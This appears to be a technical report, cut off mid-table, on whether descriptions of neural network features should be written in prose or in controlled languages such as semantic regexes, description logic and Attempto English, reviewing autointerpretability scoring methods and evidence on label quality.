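# Should Descriptions of Neural Network Features Be Written in a Formal Controlled Language?

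## Features, their labels, and the languages a label can be written in

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For large language models, which power chatbots, much of this work consists of splitting the network's internal activity into parts called features and giving each a short description, or label, of what it responds to. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, and another to discussions of neuroscience. Nearly all labels are in ordinary English, and language models write most of them. Some researchers propose using a restricted language instead, with a fixed grammar or the rules of a formal logic, so that each label has one definite meaning and a program can compare it with other labels. The choice matters to anyone who audits a model for hidden aims or dangerous dispositions, because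 an auditor facing millions of features has to rely on the labels to decide which ones to examine.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, every token has a long list of numbers called activations. Individual neurons are the obvious thing to label. In the first large project, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that only about 1,000 of those descriptions scored 0.8 or better on a scale from 0 to 1. This is partly because one neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of text, a property known as polysemanticity, and no short phrase covers them all.

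The standard explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular weighted mixture of neurons, and letting the directions overlap a little. A feature is such a direction (or, more loosely, any unit inside the network) whose activation researchers take to track some property of the input or output. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature to lay readers as a detector that lights up for one concept. That description is close enough, as long as readers remember that the concept is someone's after-the-fact guess.

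The usual tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the large one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Let x be the activations at one token. The SAE computes a strength fᵢ for each feature i, then rebuilds x as a weighted sum:

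fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_F(x) d_F

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, F is the number of features in the dictionary, and training sets the values of wᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b. It does so by making the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over a large body of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises activity, so the SAE learns to use few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Neither term measures meaning, so the SAE produces only numbered directions, and someone has to work out afterwards what, if anything, each one represents.

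The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About 65% never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million to label. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs for every layer of five models in Google's Gemma 3 family, and each SAE has between roughly 16,000 and a million features. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-12B* page can browse the features of one of these models and search their labels. A person who spent one minute on each feature would need about eight working years to get through a million. Studies that rely on manual inspection typically cover around a hundred features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

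Enthusiasm for SAEs has declined somewhat. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that it had deprioritised fundamental research on such tools, even as it published a new set of them. Feldhus and Kopf cite results in which SAEs did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect one chosen concept. But the labelling problem would remain without SAEs, because related tools such as transcoders, which imitate a step of the network's computation instead of copying its activations, also produce many unlabelled features.

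### How machines write and grade labels

Automated labelling has three steps, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran the model under study over ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked the tokens it fired on, and gave the passages to an explainer, a language model told to describe concisely what they had in common. Finally, an evaluator, also a language model, used the label to predict which other passages would activate the feature. They estimated that writing the labels costs about $200 per million features.

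The quality of labels varies a good deal. The evaluator scored 0.95 at telling active from inactive passages with the label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence". It scored 0.68 with a label that begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which seems to cover almost every noun. The quality depends partly on which passages the explainer is given. An explainer given only the passages where a feature fires hardest tends to write precise labels that miss the weaker activity, while one given passages from the whole range sometimes writes labels too broad to be useful.

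Labels are usually 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Some newer methods produce them differently. For example, *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a method that works from the feature's direction in the network.

Four scores recur in the literature. In detection, the evaluator reads a label and a plain passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passage are marked, and the evaluator decides whether those tokens are what the label describes. Researchers usually report both as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on active and inactive passages, so blind guessing scores 0.5. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines the other two scores, clarity and faithfulness. To measure clarity, the evaluator writes new text to fit the label, and the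 score is how reliably that text activates the feature more strongly than random text does. Faithfulness measures how far an experimenter can push the model into writing about the labelled concept by changing the feature's activation.

To calculate faithfulness, the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is off is subtracted from the share at the feature's most effective setting. The difference is then divided by the largest increase possible. If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and 55% at the most effective setting, the score is (0.55 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.5.

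A label can score well on one test and badly on another. Puri and colleagues discuss a feature for the idiom "under someone's belt" that was labelled "belt". Text written to fit this label often fails to activate the feature, so the label scores low on clarity. But the natural passages that do activate the feature all mention a belt, so scores based on those passages stay high.

These scores agree moderately well with human judgment. Paulo and colleagues collected human ratings for 81 labels and found a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Kim and colleagues object that language models both write and grade the labels, with no ground truth to check either against.

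Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a rule can score well on fuzzing without using the label. In stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that only counted the marked tokens reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while language models that read the label reached 0.838. The test software had put more marks on inactive passages (3.6 on average) than on active ones (1.9), and anyone who knows the number it used for inactive passages can sort the items without reading them. A fuzzing score of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence on its own that a label is good. However, Chen did not show that published rankings are wrong, and comparing two label languages on the same test items is more reliable than either score alone because the mark counts reveal the same information in both cases.

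### Controlled natural language and the PENS scheme

Between everyday English and formal logic there is a large population of engineered languages. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, lists exactly 100 with English as their base, among them Basic English, which dates from 1930 and makes do with 850 root words, and the Simplified Technical English of the aerospace industry. On Kuhn's definition, a controlled natural language has to meet four conditions:

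1. It has exactly one natural language as its base.
2. It restricts the words, the grammar or the meanings of that base language, and this is the most important difference between them.
3. Speakers of the base language can still understand it intuitively and correctly, at least to a substantial degree.
4. It is a constructed language, which somebody defined explicitly and on purpose.

Esperanto does not count as a controlled language because it draws on several natural languages. Professional jargon doesn't count either, because it develops without being designed, and formal logics are excluded because an untrained reader cannot follow them.

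Kuhn devised the PENS scheme to compare such languages by precision, expressiveness, naturalness and simplicity. Each dimension has classes numbered 1 to 5, with English at one end and propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if") at the other.

Precision is the degree to which the text alone determines the meaning. In a P1 language, nearly every sentence is at least slightly vague, and many need context to be understood. In a P5 language, every text has exactly one meaning, which a program can derive.

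Expressiveness is the range of things a language can state. An E1 language cannot make statements about everything of a kind or cannot express relations between two things. An E2 language can do both. E3 adds negation and general if-then rules, E4 adds statements about all concepts and relations, and E5 covers anything one person can communicate to another.

The naturalness scale runs from symbols and brackets (N1) through natural single sentences (N4) to whole texts that read naturally (N5). Kuhn counts a language as a controlled natural language only if it scores at least N3.

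Kuhn measures a language's simplicity by the number of pages needed to describe it exactly and completely. A language that needs one page is rated S5, one that needs up to ten is S4, and one that needs more than ten is S3. S2 and S1 are for languages that nobody can describe completely. The scale measures the work of implementing the language in software, and Kuhn warns against confusing this with how long a person needs to learn it.

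| Language | Precision | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | P1 | E5 | N5 | S1 |
| Attempto Controlled English | P4 | E3 | N4 | S3 |
| First-order logic | P5 | E3 | N1 | S4 |
| Description logic, in Manchester OWL syntax | P5 | E2 | N2 | S4 |
| Propositional logic | P5 | E1 | N1 | S5 |

Attempto Controlled English is a restricted English that software translates into first-order logic, which adds individuals, relations, "for all" and "there is" to propositional logic. Description logic is a family of logics for defining classes of things. *An Introduction to Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Applied to Multimedia* (2019) explains that most of the mainstream ones are parts of a larger one called SROIQ. For the family as a whole, Kuhn rates only expressiveness, as E2. The complete class in the table's entry for description logic applies to one way of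 writing such a logic, which uses words like "and" and "some" instead of logical symbols. In the symbolic notation, naturalness would presumably fall to N1.

PENS describes languages and does not rank them, as Kuhn says explicitly. The data support this, because a gain on one dimension tends to come with a loss on another. Across the 100 languages, the rank correlation is −0.66 between precision and expressiveness and −0.82 between expressiveness and simplicity. A language in the top class on all four dimensions seems practically impossible. A higher class is also not always useful. For instance, the step from N4 to N5 concerns the flow of whole texts, which hardly matters for a label of fifteen tokens.

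### One feature in four languages

Suppose a feature fires on a last name directly after a political title, as on "Diaz" in "Senator Diaz". Its label could take any of these forms:

| Language | Label |
|---|---|
| Free-form prose | the last name of a politician when it follows their title |
| Controlled English | Every last-name that follows a political-title activates the feature. |
| Semantic regex | [:field political title:][:field last name:] |
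| Description logic | LastName ⊓ ∃follows.PoliticalTitle |

The prose version and the semantic regex come from *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025). The controlled English and description logic versions are illustrations written for this report.

Readers need no instructions to understand the prose label, which is its great advantage. The controlled English label, in the style of Attempto, is almost as easy to read but depends on rules that the language's designer would have to write down: a hyphenated compound is one entry in the word list, and a clause with "that" describes the noun just before it. It is also stricter than it looks, because the sentence means that every last name that follows a political title activates the feature, but leaves open whether other things do too. Ruling those out takes a second sentence ("Everything that activates the feature is a last-name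 that follows a political-title"). Readers of the prose label will probably assume both claims without noticing.

A semantic regex is a pattern similar to those programmers use to search text. A "field" matches any word or phrase in a category of meaning, and two patterns written side by side match when text matching the first comes immediately before text matching the second. The full language also has parts for exact strings, word forms and context. The pattern differs slightly from the other versions because it matches the pair "Senator Diaz", while the prose picks out "Diaz" alone.

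The logical formula is the least readable and the most explicit. In a description logic, as *Consistency of UML class, object and statechart diagrams using ontology reasoners* (2022) sets out, each concept stands for a set of things and each role (here, "follows") for a set of ordered pairs. The sign ⊓ takes what two sets have in common. The expression ∃follows.PoliticalTitle collects everything that follows at least one political title. So the whole label denotes the set

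{x : x ∈ LastName, and there is a y with (x, y) ∈ follows and y ∈ PoliticalTitle}

In the sentence "Senator Diaz thanked Jones", LastName contains Diaz and Jones, and PoliticalTitle contains Senator. If "follows" means "comes directly after", its pairs are (Diaz, Senator), (thanked, Diaz) and (Jones, thanked). Only Diaz follows a title, and Diaz is a last name, so the label's extension, the set of inputs it applies to, is {Diaz}. If "follows" means "comes anywhere after", the extension also includes Jones. The formula is the same in both cases. The logic fixes how the parts combine, but someone still has to decide which words a name such as PoliticalTitle covers. For example, none of the four versions settles whether "Judge" is a political title. Kuhn deliberately leaves the link between names and what they refer to out of the precision score, on the ground that it is a problem for natural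 and formal languages alike.

A label language can have a fixed grammar, a fixed vocabulary, or both, and calling every restricted language "formal" hides the difference. Free-form prose fixes neither. A semantic regex has a fixed grammar, but a field can contain any English phrase, so [:field political title:] and [:field government office:] are equally valid. Description logic also has strict rules for combining concepts but doesn't specify which concepts there are, so its users can add names as they go or close the list. Kuhn notes that designers can declare a word list open or closed at any time, so he leaves this property out of PENS.

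A label language can also have a fixed vocabulary and little or no grammar, like the lists of approved subject terms that librarians use. Early interpretability work similarly tested networks against a predefined list of concepts. Feldhus and Kopf explain that the field moved on because such a list may miss things the network has learned that nobody thought to include. Open vocabularies have a different problem. Suppose one explainer writes LastName and another writes Surname. Both formulas are grammatical and each has an exact meaning, but a program can't infer that the two classes are the same until someone adds a statement that they are.

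## Ambiguity and vagueness in free-form labels

A common complaint about prose labels is that it's unclear exactly what they cover. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) make this complaint in detail in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They tested the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, found them unreliable, and suggested that a programming language might be a better medium than English. Their measurements support this suggestion less than they seem to, because only some of the ways a label can fail have to do with English.

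### Four faults

An ambiguous label has two or more distinct meanings. Huang and colleagues quote "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could mean that the neuron fires on all sentence-ending punctuation, most typically periods, or on periods alone. A question mark should activate the neuron only under the first reading. "Years between 2000 and 2003" is also ambiguous, since "between" may or may not include the endpoints.

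A label is vague if it has borderline cases. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" presumably covers calzone and not bicycles, but it is unclear whether it covers mozzarella, or Italian food in general. The label is arguably also ambiguous, because "related" could refer to ingredients or to similar dishes. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to".

An underspecified label is clear and correct in what it states, but leaves out something the reader needs. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". A label that mentions only "Tom" omits this condition, and it is false if people take it to mean that every "Tom" activates the feature.

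Finally, a label can be clear but wrong. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week". Huang and colleagues found that it also fired consistently on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and that the days it missed did not follow "on". Better wording for the same idea wouldn't have helped, because the label's meaning was already clear.

### A label as a set of strings

To test a label E, Huang and colleagues treat its meaning as a set of strings, written ⟦E⟧. For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and endlessly many other descriptions. In practice a short list has to stand in for the full set. Let Q be a collection of test strings and a(q) the neuron's activation on the string q. The label then amounts to this claim:

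for every q in Q, a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

In words, the neuron fires on all the strings that the label covers and on no others. A Type I error is a string that the label covers but that fails to activate the neuron. A Type II error is a string that activates the neuron although the label doesn't cover it. Precision falls with Type I errors and recall with Type II errors:

precision = (strings covered and activating) / (strings covered)

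recall = (strings covered and activating) / (strings activating)

Suppose Q consists of the four years, "pizza" and "$5.75", and the neuron fires on "2000", "2002" and "pizza". Precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/3. Their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.57.

The definition is exact, but someone still has to decide what goes into ⟦E⟧. Huang and colleagues chose to read "between" as including the end points, and they write that explanations "often need their own explanations".

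They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose labels scored at least 0.8 in the original project's own test, the top 0.6% of all labels. (Feldhus and Kopf put the number of such neurons at about 1,000.) To look for Type I errors, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that each label covered and write a sentence around each one. To look for Type II errors, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered the activating words. They used a pattern-matching program for labels about spelling and other formal features, since GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in a token. A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid.

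Average precision was 0.64 and recall 0.50, with a mean F1 score of 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00, so the GPT-4 labels carried information. The original score did not predict which labels were good, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. However, all 300 labels had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role that their labels suggest. For example, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt about the year 2000. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed from 2024 to 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, places and a few other concepts, often on many neurons at once. On most tasks, the neurons with the relevant labels had about as much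 effect as neurons picked at random. Neurons picked because their activity tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. They found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

### How a half-wrong label gets a perfect score

An original score above 0.8 and a precision of 0.64 look hard to reconcile, but Huang and colleagues show that they can easily go together. Imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. The original test used ten passages, five in which the neuron fired hardest and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. It loses marks only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If p is the share of passages in the corpus that do, the probability of this is

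1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

With p = 0.001, the probability is about 0.5%, so the label gets a perfect score about 199 times out of 200. If a test draws equally from both years, the label's precision is 0.5.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) warns that over-broad labels create an "illusion" of interpretability, because they have good recall and the original score depends disproportionately on recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports simulations with an idealised neuron that matches a concept perfectly. Recall stays the same when the tester wrongly adds inputs to the concept, and precision stays the same when the tester wrongly removes some. Even accuracy doesn't change when inputs are removed from a concept that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. A label therefore needs a test that covers both kinds of error and includes examples that could expose them. If every "Tom"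 in the data follows "Hello", no score computed on that data can show that the label should be "Tom" after "Hello" rather than just "Tom".

Newer tests use near misses, in which a feature is inactive but something similar is present. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) test labels on inactive sentences that closely resemble the active ones, which makes overly broad labels easier to catch. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with up to 50 passages per feature where the feature is inactive but another with a similar direction fires. Two language models write the labels, and each grades the other's.

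### Label quality since 2023

Most labelling work has moved from neurons to SAE features since Huang and colleagues ran their test. Puri and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 2B, using 1,000 randomly chosen units of each kind from one layer. Besides clarity and faithfulness, they measured responsiveness and purity. Responsiveness is how well a unit's activation separates natural passages with the labelled concept from passages without it. Purity is high if only passages with the concept activate the unit strongly.

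| Unit | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

SAE features are purer than neurons, and changing their activation has a modest effect on the model's output, while changing a neuron's has almost none. But SAE features score lower on clarity. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a cluster of features whose labels are close to the right concept but too imprecise to use for writing activating text. Average clarity was also lower in a larger dictionary, at 0.46 for an SAE with about 65,000 features compared with 0.57 for one with about 16,000, probably because the concepts become finer and harder to put into words. So as the units improve, imprecise labels seem to account for more of the failures.

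*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how underspecified labels are, using 722 features that human experts had labelled, mostly in three words or fewer. The features share only 235 labels, and one label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features across 18 layers and two models. Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplies 6.65 bits on average. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

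Detection scores can't show whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because two features that fire on the same texts and have the same label always get the same score. McCann proposes showing the evaluator a text that activates only the feature in question and a text that activates only a similar feature, and asking which fits the label better. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5, no better than guessing.

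McCann expects machine-written labels to do at least as badly but hasn't tested them, and they are usually several times longer. Sharing a label may also not always be a fault. Features in different layers may well respond to the same thing, and an auditor who sees the layer number next to the label won't confuse them. If two features are redundant, matching labels are helpful. In any case, restricting the language could make underspecification worse. A list of k permitted labels supplies at most log₂ k bits, so 1,000 labels supply at most 10 bits, while distinguishing every feature in a dictionary of a million takes about 20.

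### The argument against prose

Huang and colleagues' argument from ambiguity goes roughly like this:

1. People want to use labels to guide technical decisions, such as safety assessments or edits to a model. To do so, they have to know which inputs a label covers.
2. Natural language is vague, ambiguous and dependent on context. Nobody can simply remove these properties, because they allow a limited stock of words to describe almost anything.
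3. When the stakes are high, people deal with unclear words by asking each other what they meant.
4. Current explainers don't offer that option.
5. Prose labels are therefore a poor basis for technical decisions.
6. Someone could define a fragment of English with fewer of these problems, but readers would then need training to interpret it, and the great attraction of English was that they needed none.
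7. If readers need training anyway, it may be better to choose an existing formalism with exact rules, such as a programming language.

Step 4 is only partly right. An auditor who wonders about "specifically periods" can write a sentence that ends in a question mark and see whether the neuron fires. This test shows what the neuron does, which is what the auditor wants to know, even though it doesn't show what the explainer meant. But testing takes time, which labels are supposed to save. The argument is therefore stronger for labels that auditors search in bulk than for the few features they study closely.

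Steps 6 and 7 seem to leave out languages that take only a little training. They allow two options: English, with its unclear meanings, or a fully formal language, which loses the ease of English. A language that readers can learn from a page of instructions keeps most of that ease. In a small user study by Boggust and colleagues, AI experts generally understood semantic regexes after a short description and one example.

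Step 7 also leaves open which words a concept covers, as the description logic label did with PoliticalTitle. For "pizza-related", a programmer could list every food that counts, or have the program call a language model to decide. A list would set an exact boundary, but somebody would have to choose it, and the feature might not match it. With a language model, the boundary would be unclear again. A fixed grammar does remove ambiguity about how the parts of a label fit together, as with "specifically".

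### Wording, hypothesis or unit

Tests mostly don't suggest that unclear English is the main reason labels fail. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test sets, including sentences that fitted a label on one interpretation but not on another. The labels' precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 therefore come largely from clear cases, which makes these scores good evidence that the labels were bad but weak evidence that unclear English was the reason.

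They attribute most of the errors to the neurons themselves. They inspected 100 labels with Type II errors by hand. In most cases, the neuron also fired on something coherent but unrelated to the label, as a polysemantic neuron would. At least six cases involved opposites. For instance, the neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" fired about as strongly on big changes as on small ones. A better hypothesis would have been that it responds to the size or importance of a change, which is easy to express in English.

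One of their results suggests that vagueness lowers a label's precision. Labels about form, which tend to have clear boundaries, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. But features that respond to spelling may also be simpler, so the 0.16 difference doesn't isolate the effect of vague wording.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found a similar mix of causes for SAE features. They trained explainer models to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, using Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers, and then examined 100 descriptions that a language model had judged completely unlike those labels. The Neuronpedia label was at fault in 43.5% of these cases, the judge was wrong in 11%, and the feature fired too rarely to characterise easily in 18%. Only about 27% were plain errors by the explainer models.

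One of the features fires on phrases such as "rather than" and "not", and its Neuronpedia label is "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes". The words "related to" make this label vague, but no reasonable reading of it would include "rather than". Li and colleagues' "noisy/ambiguous" category consists of labels that partly misdescribe the activating passages, not labels with two meanings. They looked only at cases of extreme disagreement, so the 43.5% is not an error rate for all Neuronpedia labels.

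A more direct way to test whether the wording is at fault is to make the labels exact and see which errors remain. In an informal check for *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, language models translated some of the labels into regular expressions, which are exact search patterns. For roughly half of the features, the pattern matched the feature's activity almost perfectly, with an F1 score of at least 0.995. The other patterns were too broad to varying degrees. Exact notation didn't fix those labels because the hypothesis behind them was missing a condition. The check also shows that prose labels can be very accurate, at least for features that respond to particular words and punctuation, as many in that project do.

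Boggust and colleagues found prose and semantic regexes about equally accurate. They observe that models writing prose labels typically misidentify the activation pattern rather than misunderstand the language. The similar accuracy doesn't prove that wording is unimportant, because the models learned the regex language from a brief description and made grammatical mistakes that may have offset a gain. Ma and colleagues do report better labels from combining a structured format with an explainer that refines its labels step by step.

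Even when every label is in prose, clarity depends a good deal on the explainer, the model that writes the labels. In tests by Puri and colleagues, average clarity rose from 0.39 with the smallest Llama model to 0.61 with GPT-4o. Better prompts and data preparation also helped. On the same SAE, the labels Puri and colleagues generated had a clarity of 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the labels on Neuronpedia.

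SAEs haven't solved the problem of bad units either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines remain competitive with fully trained SAEs on four evaluation metrics, so a good score doesn't establish that a feature is a meaningful part of the model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* finds that SAEs can favour simple cues that occur alongside reasoning. The label "reasoning" on such a feature would mislead an auditor who trusted it, and a logical formula containing the concept Reasoning would mislead them in the same way.

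On this evidence, wrong hypotheses and bad units probably cause most of the measured error. But the measurements may understate the error caused by vagueness because they leave out borderline cases. Puri and colleagues have a language model rate each passage as not expressing the labelled concept, partially expressing it or clearly expressing it, and then discard the partial cases. In one set of ratings, GPT-4o marked 24,766 passages as partial and 19,716 as clear, so more than half of the passages that expressed the concept at all were borderline. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on only 45% of the partial passages, compared with 79% of the clear ones and 93% of those without the concept.

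### What vague words are good for

Some of those borderline cases may come from the features rather than the labels. A feature's activation varies in strength, and there is no reason to expect every feature to have a sharp boundary that matches a human concept. If a feature fires strongly on pizza, weakly on pasta and occasionally on cheese, "pizza and related food" is a fair summary. A label with an exact boundary would be easier to test but probably less accurate.

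Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, defends vague language. One example is a report for an oil company deciding whether to drill a well, which mentions "only minor amounts of water". The engineers reading it understood the phrase, and a small amount of water wouldn't have affected the decision, so an exact figure would have added little. Reiter also argues that explanations should communicate uncertainty openly, as this report did with words such as "possibility" and "unlikely".

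Reiter acknowledges that readers sometimes interpret vague words in unexpected ways. His defence of vague words also depends on the writer and reader sharing a background. The engineers knew how much water counted as "minor" for an oil well, but nobody has a similar sense of what counts as "related" for a feature that one machine found and another labelled.

Human experts hedge when they have the chance. In McCann's data, 70 features have an additional note, and 39 of those notes contain words such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except". Automated methods often discourage hedging. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) prints an explainer prompt with the instruction "be specific; no hedging". *SAEVerbalizer* describes a filter in which a language model treats labels such as "things" and "terms" as suspect and rejects features with mixed meanings. Such filters remove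 many useless labels, but they can also remove accurate descriptions of features with fuzzy boundaries. The features that remain will look more clearly defined than the dictionary as a whole.

Hedges in current labels are a problem mainly because readers can't tell what caused them. An explainer might write "related to" because the feature has no sharp boundary, because it was given too few passages to settle the matter, or because such phrases are common in its training text. Another label that Huang and colleagues quote is "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", where "mostly" could mean 55% or 95%. The labelling software has already recorded where the feature fires, so it could count the exceptions and print the percentage next to the label, whether the label is in plain English or any other language.

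## A pattern language for language model features

The semantic regex is probably the best-tested proposal for a restricted label language so far. Boggust and colleagues, who presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, kept English words but limited how they can be combined. Huang and colleagues' argument did not cover this kind of lightly restricted language. Semantic regexes make labels shorter and more uniform, but the evidence that they are as accurate as prose is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, and most of a label's meaning still depends on the English phrases inside it.

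### The grammar

The language has three basic parts, which match pieces of text, and four ways of restricting or combining them. The prompt that Boggust and colleagues give to the explainer illustrates the basic parts with the word "run":

| Part | Pattern | Matches | Does not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol: an exact string | [:symbol running:] | "I am running" | "she ran" |
| Lexeme: a word in all its forms | [:lexeme run:] | "she ran", "it's running quickly" | "out for a jog" |
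| Field: words or phrases related in meaning | [:field run:] | "out for a jog", "sprint for gold" | "out for a meal" |

A context limits a pattern to texts on a given subject. For example, @{:context politics:}([:field color:]) matches "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies".

Patterns written side by side must match one directly after the other, as in the label for "Senator Diaz". So [:lexeme color:][:field color:] matches "the color blue" and "colored yellow", but not "a yellow color".

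Alternation, written as a vertical bar, accepts either of two patterns. The label [:field color:] ([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:]) [:field color:] matches "red or blue" and "pink and purple" but not "red with blue".

Finally, a question mark makes the part before it optional. The pattern `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches "a red rose" and "a daisy" but not "a tall daisy". The language has no operator for repetition or negation.

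Boggust and colleagues explain all this in words, but four of the seven parts are easy to write as exact rules. If M(S) is the set of strings that a pattern S matches, then

M([:symbol X:]) = {X}

M(S T) = {st : s ∈ M(S) and t ∈ M(T)}

M(S|T) = M(S) ∪ M(T)

M(S?) = M(S) ∪ {the empty string}

Suppose [:field color:] covers exactly 11 words. The pattern for pairs of colours matches 11 × 2 × 11 = 242 strings. If "teal" also counts as a colour, the number rises to 12 × 2 × 12 = 288, so one borderline word determines whether 46 strings match.

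Lexemes, fields and contexts have no such rules. A dictionary could supply the forms of "run", but a person or a language model has to decide what counts as a colour or as politics. (Research on matching algorithms, such as *Membership Testing for Semantic Regular Expressions* (2024), assumes an outside source that answers these questions.)

### From a survey of features to a prompt

Boggust and colleagues designed the language by examining thousands of Neuronpedia features by hand, across various models and layers. They added a part to the grammar if it captured a recurring pattern, let the language describe more features and kept the language easy to understand. They stopped when new features no longer required new parts, and they report that the finished language can describe every feature they examined.

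That is weaker evidence of coverage than it sounds. They kept extending the language until it fitted the features, and a field can hold any English phrase, so nearly every feature can get some label. The features in their later tests also came from Neuronpedia.

The labelling process uses the grammar only in the explainer's prompt. Boggust and colleagues took the prompt of an existing prose method and added a short definition of the language and new worked examples. For each feature, the explainer receives ten passages of up to 32 tokens, with markers around every token that reaches at least 30% of the feature's maximum activation. Its instructions are to look first for an exact phrase among the marked words, then for forms of a single word, and then for words related in meaning. It should use as few parts as possible, and add a context only if all the passages share a topic that the pattern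 doesn't already imply. In one worked example, "for" is marked in three lines of computer code, and the right answer is `@{:context coding:}([:symbol for:])`.

The explainer writes a short explanation in English before it writes the pattern, because Boggust and colleagues found that this improved its grammar. So the labelling process still uses prose, and the new language comes in at a second step, when the explainer translates its own prose hypothesis into a pattern.

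Labels in the pattern language cost about as much to generate as prose labels. Labelling all the GPT-2 Small features in the study (about 320,000) with GPT-4o-mini would cost about $65, compared with $54 and $68 for the two prose methods. Anyone can generate these labels with Apple's Python package, *Semantic Regex*. Its documented functions fetch activations from Neuronpedia, build the prompt and send it to a language model, but none of them checks whether a label follows the pattern language's grammar or searches a text for matches.

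### Accuracy against two prose methods

Boggust and colleagues compared semantic regexes with two ways of writing prose labels. The first, token-act-pair, follows the original OpenAI project. The explainer sees five passages as lists of tokens with their activations and completes the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". The second, max-acts, follows Paulo and colleagues and shows the explainer 20 passages with the most strongly activating tokens marked. The features came from SAEs for GPT-2 Small and from two sets of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, one with about 16,000 features per layer and the other with about 65,000. The researchers tested 100 features from each layer and used GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and evaluator.

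Their statistical question was whether semantic regexes are non-inferior, meaning not worse than prose by more than a margin of 5% (presumably 0.05 on these scales). Let d be the semantic regex score minus the prose score for the same feature, with mean d̄ and standard deviation s over n features. The test statistic is

t = (d̄ + 0.05) / (s / √n)

A large enough t rules out a true deficit of 0.05 or more. Each cell below shows the mean score for semantic regexes, then the mean for max-acts, the stronger prose method, and marks results that met the margin.

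| Metric | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features | Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
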